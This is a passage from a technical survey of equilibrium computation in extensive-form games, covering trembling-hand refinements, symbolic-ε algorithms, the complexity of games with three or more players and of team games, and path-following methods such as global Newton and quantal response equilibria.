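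Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (2006), illustrate the flaw with a game called Guess-the-Ace. Player 1 can end the game at no cost or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should end the game, so its value is 0. Gambit, a widely used game theory program, solved the sequence form and returned an equilibrium in which player 2 always guesses that the card is the ace. If player 1 mistakenly makes the offer, this guess wins about $19 on average, while guessing that the card is not the ace would win about $981.

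Gambit returns a correct equilibrium. Player 1's best response to either guess is to end the game, so both guesses are equally good in player 2's linear program.

Sometimes the solution doesn't specify any action. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with γ = 1, player 1 always bets the king, so *x*(K*k*), *x*(K*kf*) and *x*(K*kc*) are all zero. The probability of calling after a check is then 0 ÷ 0.

### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

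Equilibrium refinements add conditions that rule out such strategies. Five are especially relevant to game trees:

- **Subgame-perfect equilibrium.** The strategies form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that starts at a single node and doesn't cut through an information set.
- **Sequential equilibrium.** At every information set, the player has beliefs about how likely each node is and plays optimally from there on, given those beliefs. The beliefs must be a limit of those that arise when every action has a small positive probability.
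- **Normal-form perfect equilibrium.** With two players, as noted earlier, this means that neither uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- **Extensive-form perfect equilibrium.** Every action at every information set must have at least some small probability, as if the players' hands trembled. The refined equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities go to zero.
- **Quasi-perfect equilibrium.** Players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but plan as if they will make none themselves.

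Every extensive-form perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Quasi-perfect equilibria are also normal-form perfect. Pimienta and Shen cite a proof that for almost all payoffs, every sequential equilibrium is extensive-form perfect. But card games have many leaves with equal payoffs, so they can be exceptions.

Subgame perfection does not help in Guess-the-Ace, because player 2's two nodes are in the same information set and the game therefore has no proper subgame. In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 must assign probability 1/52 to the card being the ace, even after the unexpected question, and so must guess that it isn't.

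Sequential and normal-form perfect equilibria can each allow bad play that the other excludes. Suppose player 1 can give player 2 another $1,000 after the guess. Player 1 might reward only a guess of the ace, so that guess is no longer dominated and can occur in a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium rules it out because player 1 would never give the money away.

Conversely, a sequential equilibrium can include a dominated choice, which normal-form perfection rules out. Miltersen and Sørensen give an example in a version of Kuhn poker where players can raise a bet by 1. When player 1 checks with the best card and player 2 bets, the computed strategy only calls. Raising can't do worse, and it wins an extra 1 if player 2 calls the raise. But a sensible player 2 never calls the raise, so player 1's choice not to raise is consistent with sequential equilibrium.

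### The effect of fearing one's own mistakes

An extensive-form perfect equilibrium can include a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose player 1 can stop a zero-sum game for a payoff of 0, or continue. After continuing, player 1 can either lose 1 or pass the move to player 2, who can give player 1 either 1 or 0. Stopping is weakly dominated, because continuing and then passing never loses and wins 1 if player 2 gives up 1 by mistake.

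Now suppose every action must have probability at least ε. If player 1 continues, they throw away 1 with probability ε and receive the gift with probability (1 − ε)ε, so their average payoff is −ε². Player 1 should therefore stop, however small ε is, so stopping is extensive-form perfect. Quasi-perfection ignores a player's own future mistakes. Without those mistakes, player 1 expects about ε from continuing, so continuing is the only quasi-perfect choice.

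If player 1's mistakes were much rarer than player 2's, continuing would also be extensive-form perfect. Miltersen and Sørensen cite a voting game by Jean-François Mertens (1995) in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium involves a dominated strategy. Mertens concluded that quasi-perfection was the better concept.

### Computing with a symbolic ε

Miltersen and Sørensen find a quasi-perfect equilibrium by giving every sequence of *k* actions a minimum weight of ε^*k* in the realization plan. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium instead requires each sequence to have at least ε times the weight of the sequence it extends by one action. The table shows player 1's resulting equilibrium strategies in the gift game, where player 2 gives the gift with probability ε.

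| Player 1's sequence | Minimum, quasi-perfect | Weight | Minimum, extensive-form perfect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ε | ε | ε | 1 − ε |
| Continue | ε | 1 − ε | ε | ε |
| Continue, throw away | ε² | ε² | ε × weight of "continue" | ε² |
| Continue, pass | ε² | 1 − ε − ε² | ε × weight of "continue" | ε − ε² |

In the quasi-perfect version, player 1 throws away a payoff of 1 with probability ε² whether they usually continue or not, so this mistake gives them no reason to stop. In the other version, continuing more often also means throwing away the payoff of 1 more often.

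For the quasi-perfect version, the programs from earlier sections need only small changes. The condition *x* ≥ 0 becomes *x* ≥ *k*(ε), where *k*(ε) lists the minimum weights, and complementary slackness becomes

*rᵀ*(*x* − *k*(ε)) = 0,

with the same changes for player 2. Each sequence now either has its minimum weight or is a best choice. The matrices stay the same, and ε appears only in the constants.

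The algorithm never needs a value for ε. Lemke's algorithm, or the simplex method in zero-sum games, uses the constants to find which variable reaches zero first, and this only requires comparing polynomials in ε. When ε is very small, the polynomial with the smaller constant term is smaller. Ties are broken by the coefficients of ε, then those of ε², and so on. So 2 + 5ε is less than 2 + 6ε, and both are less than 3 − 100ε. The result is a pair of strategies written as polynomials in ε, valid for every sufficiently small ε.

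The last step has to take the limit of the behavior strategies as ε goes to zero. In the extensive-form perfect column, the weights of "continue" and "continue, pass" both go to zero, but their ratio is 1 − ε, which goes to 1, so player 1 should pass after continuing by mistake. Taking the limit of the realization plan first would give 0 ÷ 0 again.

### The cost of refinement

In general-sum games, finding a quasi-perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. It is at least as hard because every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and the path that Lemke's algorithm follows shows that the problem is in PPAD.

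In zero-sum games, Miltersen and Sørensen proved that such strategies can be computed in polynomial time. The symbolic simplex method has no such guarantee, so their proof replaces ε with a specific number, ½*n*^(−*n*−1)*V*^(−2*n*−1), where *n* is the number of equations and *V* the largest coefficient. The conditions for a solution to be optimal are polynomials in ε, and at or below this value each polynomial has the same sign as its first nonzero coefficient. A set of variables that is optimal for the linear program at this value therefore remains optimal for all smaller positive values. The number has polynomially many digits, but that is too many for practical use.

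Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, proved the same two results for extensive-form perfect equilibria. Here the minimum weights multiply unknowns by ε, so ε appears in the coefficients of the program as well. Treating ε as a symbol is then risky, because the degrees of the polynomials in an earlier algorithm could grow exponentially. They instead proved that setting ε to a sufficiently small number with polynomially many digits always works. With a larger fixed ε, the same program finds equilibria for players who actually make mistakes that often, such as robots with imperfect control.

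*Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) made these computations practical. For a version of Leduc poker with five ranks, the value of ε that is guaranteed to yield a quasi-perfect equilibrium is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. The paper's algorithm instead starts with a moderate value such as 1/10, solves the linear program, and tests whether the same set of variables stays optimal as ε goes to zero. It does this by expanding each optimality condition as a power series in ε and checking the sign of the first nonzero term. If the test fails, it halves ε and tries again. It never needed a value below 1/327,680.

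| Game | Leaves | Nash | Quasi-perfect: new / best earlier | Extensive-form perfect: new / earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 30 | 1 ms | 80 ms / 28 ms | 6 ms / 14 ms |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 5,500 | 0.4 s | 7 s / 28 min | 61 s / over 6 h |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 32,724 | 5 s | 52 s / over 6 h | 23 min / over 6 h |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 13,824 | 1 min | 3.4 min / over 6 h | 2.5 min / over 6 h |

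These games are still tiny compared with the ones CFR can handle. Regret minimization and smoothing methods can also solve games in which every action has a fixed minimum probability, but they produce only approximate equilibria. A blunder at a decision reached only after a rare mistake barely affects the equilibrium gap, so a strategy with a small gap can still play badly there. *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (2024) addresses this problem and notes that earlier algorithms either were not guaranteed to reach exact refinements or did not scale.

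### Making costly mistakes rarer

Quasi-perfection does not require worse mistakes to be less likely. Suppose player 1 has one good action and two bad ones, which lower player 1's payoff by 1 and 1,000, and player 2 learns only that player 1 chose a bad one. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 2 may assume it was the one that loses 1,000. In a quasi-proper equilibrium, a worse action must be at most ε times as likely as a better one, so player 2 has to assume it was the one that loses 1.

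Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, build the requirements of quasi-proper equilibrium into the sequence form. At a first decision with three actions, a player can assign the probabilities 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε² to the actions in any order, or use any mixture of these six assignments. The player gives the largest probability to the best action and the smallest to the worst. Later decisions use higher powers of ε. Describing these sets of strategies directly takes 2^*m* − 2 inequalities for *m* actions, but a method by Michel Goemans needs only about *m* log *m*.

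As in the quasi-perfect case, ε appears only in the constants, so the same algorithms apply. Finding a quasi-proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players but takes polynomial time in zero-sum games. When every decision has two actions, quasi-proper and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide.

### Following a curved path

The method of von Stengel and colleagues follows a path of straight segments to a normal-form perfect equilibrium, but it only works for two players. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, extended the approach to any number of players. They also give each sequence a minimum weight, but they require the minimums for the sequences that continue from an information set to add up to the minimum for the sequence leading to it. This is equivalent to making each player follow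 a fixed mixed strategy with a tiny probability and letting them choose freely otherwise, so mistakes affect complete plans instead of single decisions. They proved that the limits of these games' equilibria, as the minimums shrink to zero, are exactly the normal-form perfect equilibria.

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of several players' unknowns, so the path is curved. Hou and colleagues add logarithms of the players' probabilities to their payoffs, which keeps the path smooth and away from zero probabilities. The weight on the logarithms shrinks to zero along the path. The program repeatedly takes a step in the path's current direction and then corrects the error.

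They compared this method with two others, based on John Harsanyi's tracing procedures, on random games with three and four players, using 20 games of each size. The table shows how often the methods failed to finish within the set limits on some of the three-player games.

| Moves per play, actions per move | Leaves | Logarithmic method | Linear tracing | Logarithmic tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
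| 5, 2 | 32 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 7, 2 | 128 | 0% | 70% | 25% |
| 8, 2 | 256 | 20% | 95% | 25% |
| 4, 6 | 1,296 | 80% | 100% | 95% |

Hou and colleagues' method had failures on the largest three-player games, although they describe it as never failing. It had none on the four-player games, but linear tracing was often faster there. The method's median running time also grew tenfold when the number of leaves doubled from 128 to 256, so it is reliable only for small trees.

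### Results against fallible opponents

Refined strategies are meant to do better against opponents who make mistakes, but the few tests give mixed results. Farina and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Jiří Čermák and colleagues on two small poker games with six cards, using two models of how opponents err. Equilibria that only avoided dominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. All the refined strategies came close to the best result that any equilibrium strategy could achieve, so a more sophisticated refinement could gain little. Farina and colleagues argue that this would not hold in general, because few poker strategies are dominated and a player can always hope the opponent will make a mistake later.

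Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, report a more favorable result for a version of quasi-perfect equilibrium that assumes only the opponent makes mistakes. This assumption suits a program that always carries out its strategy exactly. Their refinement took less time to compute than earlier ones and tended to do better than an ordinary equilibrium strategy against imperfect opponents. The test games included an endgame from Libratus's match against professionals.

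In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) objects to how these refinements model mistakes. If an opponent makes a bet that should never occur, equal trembles imply that the bet was equally likely with every hand, so it gives no information about their cards. But someone who chooses a strange bet size may still have chosen carefully which hands to bet. Ganzfried's alternative allows for mistakes only in actions the other players can observe and assumes the opponent otherwise plays as well as possible.

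## How much harder do three or more players make the problem?

A two-player game with rational payoffs has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities, and Lemke's algorithm can compute one exactly. With three players, each player's payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear and all their solutions can be irrational. No algorithm can print an irrational number in full, so "computing an equilibrium" needs a different definition, and the difficulty depends on which one we choose.

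### A game whose only equilibrium is irrational

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) uses a construction by Bubelis that turns a polynomial into a three-player game. In the game for 2*x*² − 1, player 1 chooses A or B, and players 2 and 3 each choose 0, 1 or 2, without seeing each other's choices.

- Player 1 gets 0 for A. For B, player 1 gets 2, 0 or −1, depending on whether player 2 chose 0, 1 or 2.
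- Player 2 gets 1 for choosing the same number as player 3, and 0 otherwise.
- Player 3 gets 1 for choosing the number after player 2's, where 0 comes after 2. If player 1 chose A, player 3 loses 1 for choosing the same number as player 2. If player 1 chose B, player 3 loses 1 for choosing 0.

Let *x* be the probability that player 1 chooses A. In every equilibrium, player 2 chooses 0, 1 and 2 in the proportions *x*² : *x* : 1, which makes player 3's three choices equally good. Choosing B then earns player 1 an average of

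(2*x*² − 1) / (1 + *x* + *x*²),

while choosing A earns 0. If this fraction were positive, player 1 would always choose B, so *x* would be 0 and the fraction would be −1. If it were negative, player 1 would always choose A, so *x* would be 1 and the fraction would be 1/3. The fraction must therefore be zero, and *x* = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Player 2 chooses the three numbers with probabilities of about 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and player 3 chooses each with probability 1/3. The game has no other equilibrium.

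All the payoffs are small whole numbers, and the game tree has only 27 nodes. Bubelis showed that any real root of any polynomial in one variable can appear, after scaling, as a probability in an equilibrium of some three-player game.

### Nearly an equilibrium, or near an equilibrium

One can restate the problem by asking for either an ε-equilibrium or a strong approximation, which is a strategy profile where every probability is within δ of its value in some actual equilibrium. Rounding the probabilities in the example to three decimal places gives both, with small ε and δ.

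A profile close enough to an equilibrium is always an ε-equilibrium, but an ε-equilibrium can be far from every equilibrium. This can happen even with two players, as when a player always chooses an action that pays 10⁻⁶ less than another. But Etessami and Yannakakis proved that for every two-player game and every δ, there is an ε with polynomially many digits that is small enough that every ε-equilibrium is within δ of an equilibrium.

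With more players, ε may need exponentially many digits, because the players' probabilities can multiply each other. A game can therefore square a number repeatedly, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. After *m* squarings the number is *t* = 2^(−2^*m*), which is about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for *m* = 10, while the size of the game grows only polynomially with *m*.

Etessami and Yannakakis use this to build a four-player game with a single equilibrium, in which player 1 uses two particular actions with probabilities proportional to *t* and 2*t*. Player 4 names one of these actions and gets 1 if player 1 plays it. Player 4 should always name the second action, which is twice as likely. But always naming the first lowers player 4's expected payoff by less than *t*, so the profile with this change is a *t*-equilibrium. Player 4 names the first action with probability 1 in this profile and probability 0 in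 the equilibrium. Ruling out this profile takes an ε smaller than *t*, and for *m* = 20 such an ε has more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point.

Being far from an exact equilibrium hardly matters to someone who wants advice on how to play, because a loss of 10⁻³⁰⁸ is negligible. It does matter if the equilibrium is supposed to predict what players will do. Etessami and Yannakakis compare the situation to a physical system in which the forces almost cancel, but the point where they balance exactly is far away.

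### Turning many players into two

Adding players does not move the ε-equilibrium problem into a harder complexity class. *The Game World Is Flat* (Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2006) gives a polynomial-time reduction from tree games with perfect recall and any number of players to two-player games given as payoff tables. Finding an ε-equilibrium of a many-player tree game is therefore in PPAD, and the two-player general-sum problem is already PPAD-complete.

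The reduction uses the small games that perform arithmetic, which Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, developed to prove that equilibria are hard to find. Here the same tools show that trees are no harder than tables. The main steps are:

1. Represent each action probability in the tree by an extra player with two moves, 0 and 1, whose probability of choosing 1 is that number.
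2. Add gates that multiply these numbers along the paths of the tree, which gives the probability of reaching each node, and then compute the expected payoff of each action.
3. Add comparison gates that take probability away from any action that pays less than another action at the same information set.
4. Let two players act for everyone in this network, as in the hardness proof for two-player games. Each extra player interacts with only a few others, so the payoff table stays polynomial in size.

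An equilibrium of the table then contains the action probabilities for the original tree.

*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2021) describes an error in the published proof sketch. The sketch assumes that the players' strategies always determine the probability of each node in an information set, given that play has reached the set. If play never reaches the set, this probability is 0/0. Daskalakis and colleagues sent Etessami a correction that starts the calculation from the last node that all paths to the set share. Etessami also proved the result another way, so it doesn't depend on the correction.

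The reduction establishes how hard the problem is, but it is impractical for solving actual games. Kuhn poker with three players and four cards has 24 deals and 312 leaves, and the reduction would need hundreds of gates. Each gate would get well under 1 percent of a player's probability in the table, so the gates would work only if the solver used an ε far smaller than that. Errors also build up from gate to gate along the tree. The resulting table is a general-sum game with hundreds of rows and columns, and the known methods for such games can take exponentially many steps.

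### Fixed points and FIXP

Finding a point near an actual equilibrium is a different problem, and its difficulty comes from Nash's own existence proof. Nash defined a function that takes a strategy profile and gives more probability to actions that would pay more than the player's current strategy. Let an action's gain be the amount the player would earn by switching to it, or zero if switching would lose money. The action's new probability is

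(old probability + gain of this action) / (1 + sum of the gains of all the player's actions).

For example, suppose a player mixes two actions equally and would gain 0.2 by switching to the first. The function raises the first action's probability from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2 ≈ 0.58. A profile that the function leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a bounded convex region (including its boundary) to itself has a fixed point.

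Nash's function uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and maxima. Etessami and Yannakakis defined FIXP as the class of problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a function given by a polynomial-size circuit of these operations and minima. FIXP_a is the approximate version, where the task is to find a point within δ of some fixed point in every coordinate.

Computing an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete, and strong approximation is FIXP_a-complete. Finding a fixed point of a function computed by an algebraic circuit can therefore be reduced to finding an equilibrium of a three-player game. If the circuits can only add, take maxima and multiply by constants, the class becomes PPAD, for which two-player games are complete. Going from two players to three thus corresponds to allowing circuits to multiply variables by each other.

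An ε-equilibrium corresponds to a point that Nash's function moves only slightly. Herbert Scarf's algorithm from the 1960s finds such points by cutting the space of strategies into tiny cells and labeling each corner with a coordinate that the function lowers there. It then walks from cell to neighboring cell until it reaches one whose corners together have all the labels. This is another path with an end, which is why the problem is in PPAD. The function barely moves any point in the final cell, but the cell need not contain a fixed point.

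### Adding square roots

The square-root-sum problem is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. For example, √2 + √1128 is about 34.99992, so it is at most 35, but rounding to three decimal places would hide the difference. The problem comes up when comparing the lengths of routes between points on a map. With many roots, the sum could be extremely close to the limit without equaling it, and no one has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to decide. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, it has been an open question since the 1970s whether the problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that are easy to check.

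They showed that strong approximation of equilibria is at least as hard as this problem. Given the numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ and the limit *k*, they choose a large number *R* and use Bubelis's construction with the polynomial *R*²*x*² − *d*ᵢ to make a probability proportional to √*d*ᵢ/*R*. Further gates add these numbers and produce *k*/*R*. As in the squaring example, a last player then has to name the larger of the two results. The game has a single equilibrium, in which this player names the sum with probability 1 if it exceeds *k* and with probability 0 if it is below *k*. (A separate polynomial-time test handles the case where the two are equal.)

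An algorithm that estimates this probability to within 0.49 would therefore solve the square-root-sum problem. The same holds for the more general problem of deciding whether a number computed by a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Such a number can have exponentially many digits, so writing it out can take exponential time.

In a two-player game, once we know which actions the players use, finding an equilibrium only requires solving a linear problem. In three-player games, the problem can be as hard as square-root sum even if we know that the only equilibrium uses every action. The best known upper bound for strong approximation is PSPACE, so the running time may be exponential.

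### Strong approximation for game trees

These results are about payoff tables, and a game tree's table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Bernhard von Stengel's sequence form gives a polynomial-size nonlinear program whose optimal solutions are the equilibria of a many-player tree, which also leads to a PSPACE bound. Etessami improved on this by determining the exact complexity for trees with perfect recall and three or more players.

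| Kind of equilibrium | Point within δ of an actual one | "Almost" version |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, subgame-perfect | FIXP_a-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect | FIXP_a-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Sequential, including the players' beliefs | FIXP_a-complete | Not treated separately |

The "almost" versions allow a small error in the equilibrium conditions. The hardness half of each result was already known, since any three-player table can be written as a small tree. Etessami showed that trees, and the stricter kinds of equilibrium, are no harder than three-player tables.

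The proof assigns a separate agent to each information set, with the same payoffs as the player who moves there. Three-player Kuhn poker has 48 information sets with two actions each, so a payoff table for these agents would have 2⁴⁸ cells, about 280 trillion. In an earlier version of the paper, Etessami (2014) explains why this table need not be written out. The expected payoff of a profile is a sum with one term per leaf, and each term is the leaf's payoff times the probabilities along the path to it. For three-player Kuhn poker the sum has 312 terms, and a small circuit can compute it directly from the behavior strategies.

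Etessami uses such a circuit to build a function similar to Nash's, but it gives every action a small positive probability. At a fixed point, an action that is not a best choice for its agent has probability at most ε. As ε goes to zero, these fixed points approach extensive-form perfect equilibria. To get within δ of one, ε may have to be as small as the numbers in the squaring example, which the circuit can produce by repeated squaring. Points that the function moves only slightly give the "almost" versions, and a path through cells like Scarf's can find them.

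The small probabilities are needed even if we only want a Nash equilibrium, because without them a player's agents can each be choosing optimally on their own when the player could gain by changing several choices at once. Suppose player 1 can stop for a payoff of 0, or continue and then choose between losing 1 and winning 1, with a separate agent making each choice. If the first agent stops and the second would choose to lose, neither gains by changing its choice alone, because the first would lose 1 by continuing and play never reaches the second. But player 1 could win 1 by changing both choices. If play reaches the second decision with even a tiny probability, the second agent prefers to win, and then the first prefers to continue. The small probabilities also remove the 0 ÷ 0 problem from the earlier proof sketch.

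Recognizing a refined equilibrium can be harder than approximating one. Checking whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium is easy, but it is NP-hard to decide whether a given profile of a three-player normal-form game is trembling-hand perfect.

Hansen and Lund extended the FIXP_a result to quasi-proper equilibria, in which worse mistakes must be much rarer than milder ones. They left open whether computing such an equilibrium exactly is in FIXP. The difficulty is that a refined equilibrium is a limit of fixed points of functions that depend on ε, as ε goes to zero, so it need not be a fixed point of any one of them.

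### Zero-sum games with an extra player

The zero-sum condition makes two-player games easy, but it doesn't help in general once there are three players. We can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The third player can't influence anything, so the other two have the same equilibria as before. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard as two-player general-sum games. Adding a fourth player to a three-player game in the same way shows that strong approximation is FIXP_a-complete in four-player zero-sum games.

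### Two teams

This trick doesn't work if the players form two teams, where teammates get the same payoff and the other team gets its negative. If teammates could base their choices on a shared random draw, each team would act like a single player, and linear programming would solve the table game. But a Nash equilibrium requires teammates to randomize independently.

For example, suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails, and an opponent guesses heads or tails. The team wins 1 if the teammates match each other and the guess is wrong. If they could both follow one shared coin toss, they would win half the time. If they toss separate coins, they win only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. "Both heads" and "both tails" are sensible plans, but teammates who randomize between them independently sometimes fail to match. The set of the team's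 possible strategies is therefore not convex, so linear programming no longer applies.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, settled how hard these games are.

| Teams | Finding an ε-equilibrium | Size of ε in the result |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time | Exact solution possible |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
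| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Shrinks like a power of 1/(size of the game) |

CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, a class of problems that repeated small improvements can solve, though possibly very slowly. A problem in CLS is therefore probably easier than a PPAD-complete one. Before the 2026 paper, *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) had shown that the problem is CLS-complete even with two players against one. So three-player zero-sum games are probably somewhat easier when two of the players share a goal, though not easy.

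With two players on each side, this advantage disappears. The problem is then as hard as in two-player general-sum games, with the same limit on how running time can depend on 1/ε. This also holds for trees with perfect recall.

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem whose gates only have to handle the values 0, 1 and "undefined", and builds on a result by Bernasconi and Castiglioni about min-max problems. Each circuit value corresponds to how far apart the two teams' variables are. The first version of the construction contains products of three variables belonging to different players on the same team, so it would need teams of three.

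To reduce each team to two players, Anagnostides and colleagues rewrite each product of three variables as a combination of cubes and approximate each cube with tangent lines. The tangent to *x*³ at a point *p* is 3*p*²*x* − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.52 it gives 0.14, while the cube is 0.1406. An additional variable selects the right tangent from a fine grid of them. The payoffs then contain only products of two variables, so two players per team are enough.

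Kalogiannis and colleagues found in 2023 that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in games between two teams of two. Anagnostides and colleagues see their own theorem as an explanation for this failure. They leave open whether allowing a constant error makes the problem easier, since no one has extended Rubinstein's lower bound for general-sum tables to team games with a fixed number of players.

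## What do algorithms for three or more players achieve?

Two families of algorithms produce strategies for games with three or more players. Path-following methods are designed to find a Nash equilibrium, but they work only on small or specially structured games. Regret minimization handles games as large as six-player poker, but outside two-player zero-sum games it guarantees something weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

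### Following a path from an easy game

Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's global Newton method (2003) first adds a fixed bonus to each player's payoff for each action, whatever the others do. If the bonuses are large enough, each player takes the action with the largest bonus, so the equilibrium is obvious. The method then shrinks the bonuses and tracks the equilibrium as it moves. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) explains the method and extends it to larger games.

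The method needs an equation that only equilibria satisfy. Let σ list the action probabilities of all players, and let *V*(σ) list what each action would pay its owner if the others followed σ. Let *R* be the operation that replaces any list of numbers with the nearest valid list of probabilities. Then σ is an equilibrium exactly when

*R*(σ + *V*(σ)) = σ.

For example, suppose a player mixes two actions equally and their payoffs are 0.6 and 0.2. Adding the payoffs to the probabilities gives 1.1 and 0.7, and the nearest valid probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The strategy has changed, so the equal mix is not an equilibrium. If both payoffs were 0.6, the sums would both be 1.1, and *R* would return the original 0.5 and 0.5.

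With bonuses *b* scaled by a number λ, the equation becomes

*F(w, λ)* = *w* − *R(w)* − *V(R(w))* − λ*b* = 0,

where *R(w)* is the strategy profile. The path starts at λ = 1 and reaches an equilibrium of the original game when λ = 0. To stay on it, small changes in *w* and λ must keep *F* at zero:

(∇*F*) *dw* = *b dλ*,

where ∇*F* is the matrix of slopes of *F* with respect to *w*. The program solves these linear equations, takes a step, and recomputes the matrix. As in Lemke's algorithm, the path may turn around, so λ sometimes has to rise before it can fall to zero.

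For each pair of actions belonging to two different players, the matrix contains the expected payoff when those players choose these actions and everyone else follows the current strategies. With two players, there are no other players, so the entries are constant and the path consists of straight segments. If only one action has a bonus, this path is the Lemke–Howson path. With three players, the entries depend on the third player's probabilities, so the path curves.

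For game trees, σ holds realization plans, the bonuses go to sequences, and *R* finds the nearest valid realization plan by solving a quadratic program. A player who reaches an information set with probability zero can do anything there, which creates a continuum of equilibria and can make the path split. Blum and colleagues therefore require every realization probability to be at least 10⁻⁴, so the result is an equilibrium among players who make occasional mistakes.

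For almost every choice of bonuses, the path is a single curve that crosses λ = 0 an odd number of times, so following it leads to at least one equilibrium. There is no proven bound on the number of steps.

### Losing the path

A program takes steps of finite length, so small errors push it off the curve. Every few steps, it uses Newton's method to return. If that fails, it changes the bonuses so that its current position satisfies the equation exactly. This change, which Govindan and Wilson call a wobble, removes the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The program can then cycle, in which case it has to restart with new random bonuses.

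Blum and colleagues tested the method on network games, in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbors. They had to restart in 29 percent of the games, 2.2 times on average, and up to 8 or 9 times on some of the largest ones. A better starting point often helps. It can be found by approximating the game near the current strategies as a sum of two-player games, solving it with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, and repeating. When this worked, following the path took less than a second, but on 18 large games the approximation still hadn't converged after 10 restarts.

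The method solved network games with up to 45 players and three actions each, with errors of at most 10⁻¹². It also solved tree games, including a two-stage game in which nine landowners build along a road. That game's tree has 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million leaves, but the program computed the expected payoffs without building it, by applying standard methods for probability networks to the network of who affects whom.

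Games without such structure are much harder, as Hou and colleagues found on random three-player trees.

### Players who make fewer and fewer mistakes

Another path starts from players who choose completely at random and become more and more precise. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey treated each information set as a separate decision maker who chooses better actions more often. In the logit version of their model, the probability of action *a* at information set *I* is

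*b(a)* = exp(λ*u(a)*) / Σ exp(λ*u(a′)*),

where the sum covers all actions at *I*, and *u(a)* is the expected payoff of *a* once play has reached *I*. This is the softmax from the section on first-order methods, except that all players use it at once and each player's payoffs depend on the others' probabilities. (Here λ measures precision, so the path runs from zero toward infinity.) At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choices approach best responses.

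*Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (Turocy, 2010) gives an algorithm for following this path and notes that any limit of such points is a sequential equilibrium. The algorithm works with the logarithms of the probabilities because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds very small probabilities to zero. For example, if λ is 1,000 and one action's payoff is 1 lower than another's, its relative probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

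Gambit uses this method. It predicts the next point from the direction of the path, corrects the prediction with Newton's method, and adjusts its step size according to how quickly the correction converges. By default it stops when no player could gain more than 10⁻⁸ of the payoff range by deviating. In the manual's example, a small two-player game by Reinhard Selten, λ exceeds a million by the end.

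*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) analyzes a three-player game, also by Selten, that shows how the path narrows down the possible equilibria. Player 1 chooses L or R. After L, player 2 can stop, with payoffs of 1, 3 and 0 for the three players, or pass. After a pass, player 1 can stop, with payoffs of 2, 0 and 0, or continue to player 3. Player 3 can't tell whether play arrived this way or directly after R.

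| Player 3's choice | After R | After L, pass, continue |
|---|---|---|
| L₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5 |
| R₃ | 3, 0, 3 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses R and player 3 chooses R₃, with payoffs of 3, 0 and 3. Player 2 must stop with probability at least 1/3, or player 1 would choose L. But if player 2 had to move, passing would give player 2 a payoff of 4 and stopping only 3, so this equilibrium is not sequential and the path can't end there. The other equilibria are a family in which player 1 chooses L and player 2 stops, and one in which all three players randomize.

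At λ = 0.1, player 2 stops about 55 percent of the time and player 3 chooses R₃ about 54 percent of the time, while player 1 is still almost indifferent. Hou's own method treats complete plans as the choices but uses the sequence form with a dilated entropy penalty to avoid listing them. Its path can start from any point.

### What low regret guarantees

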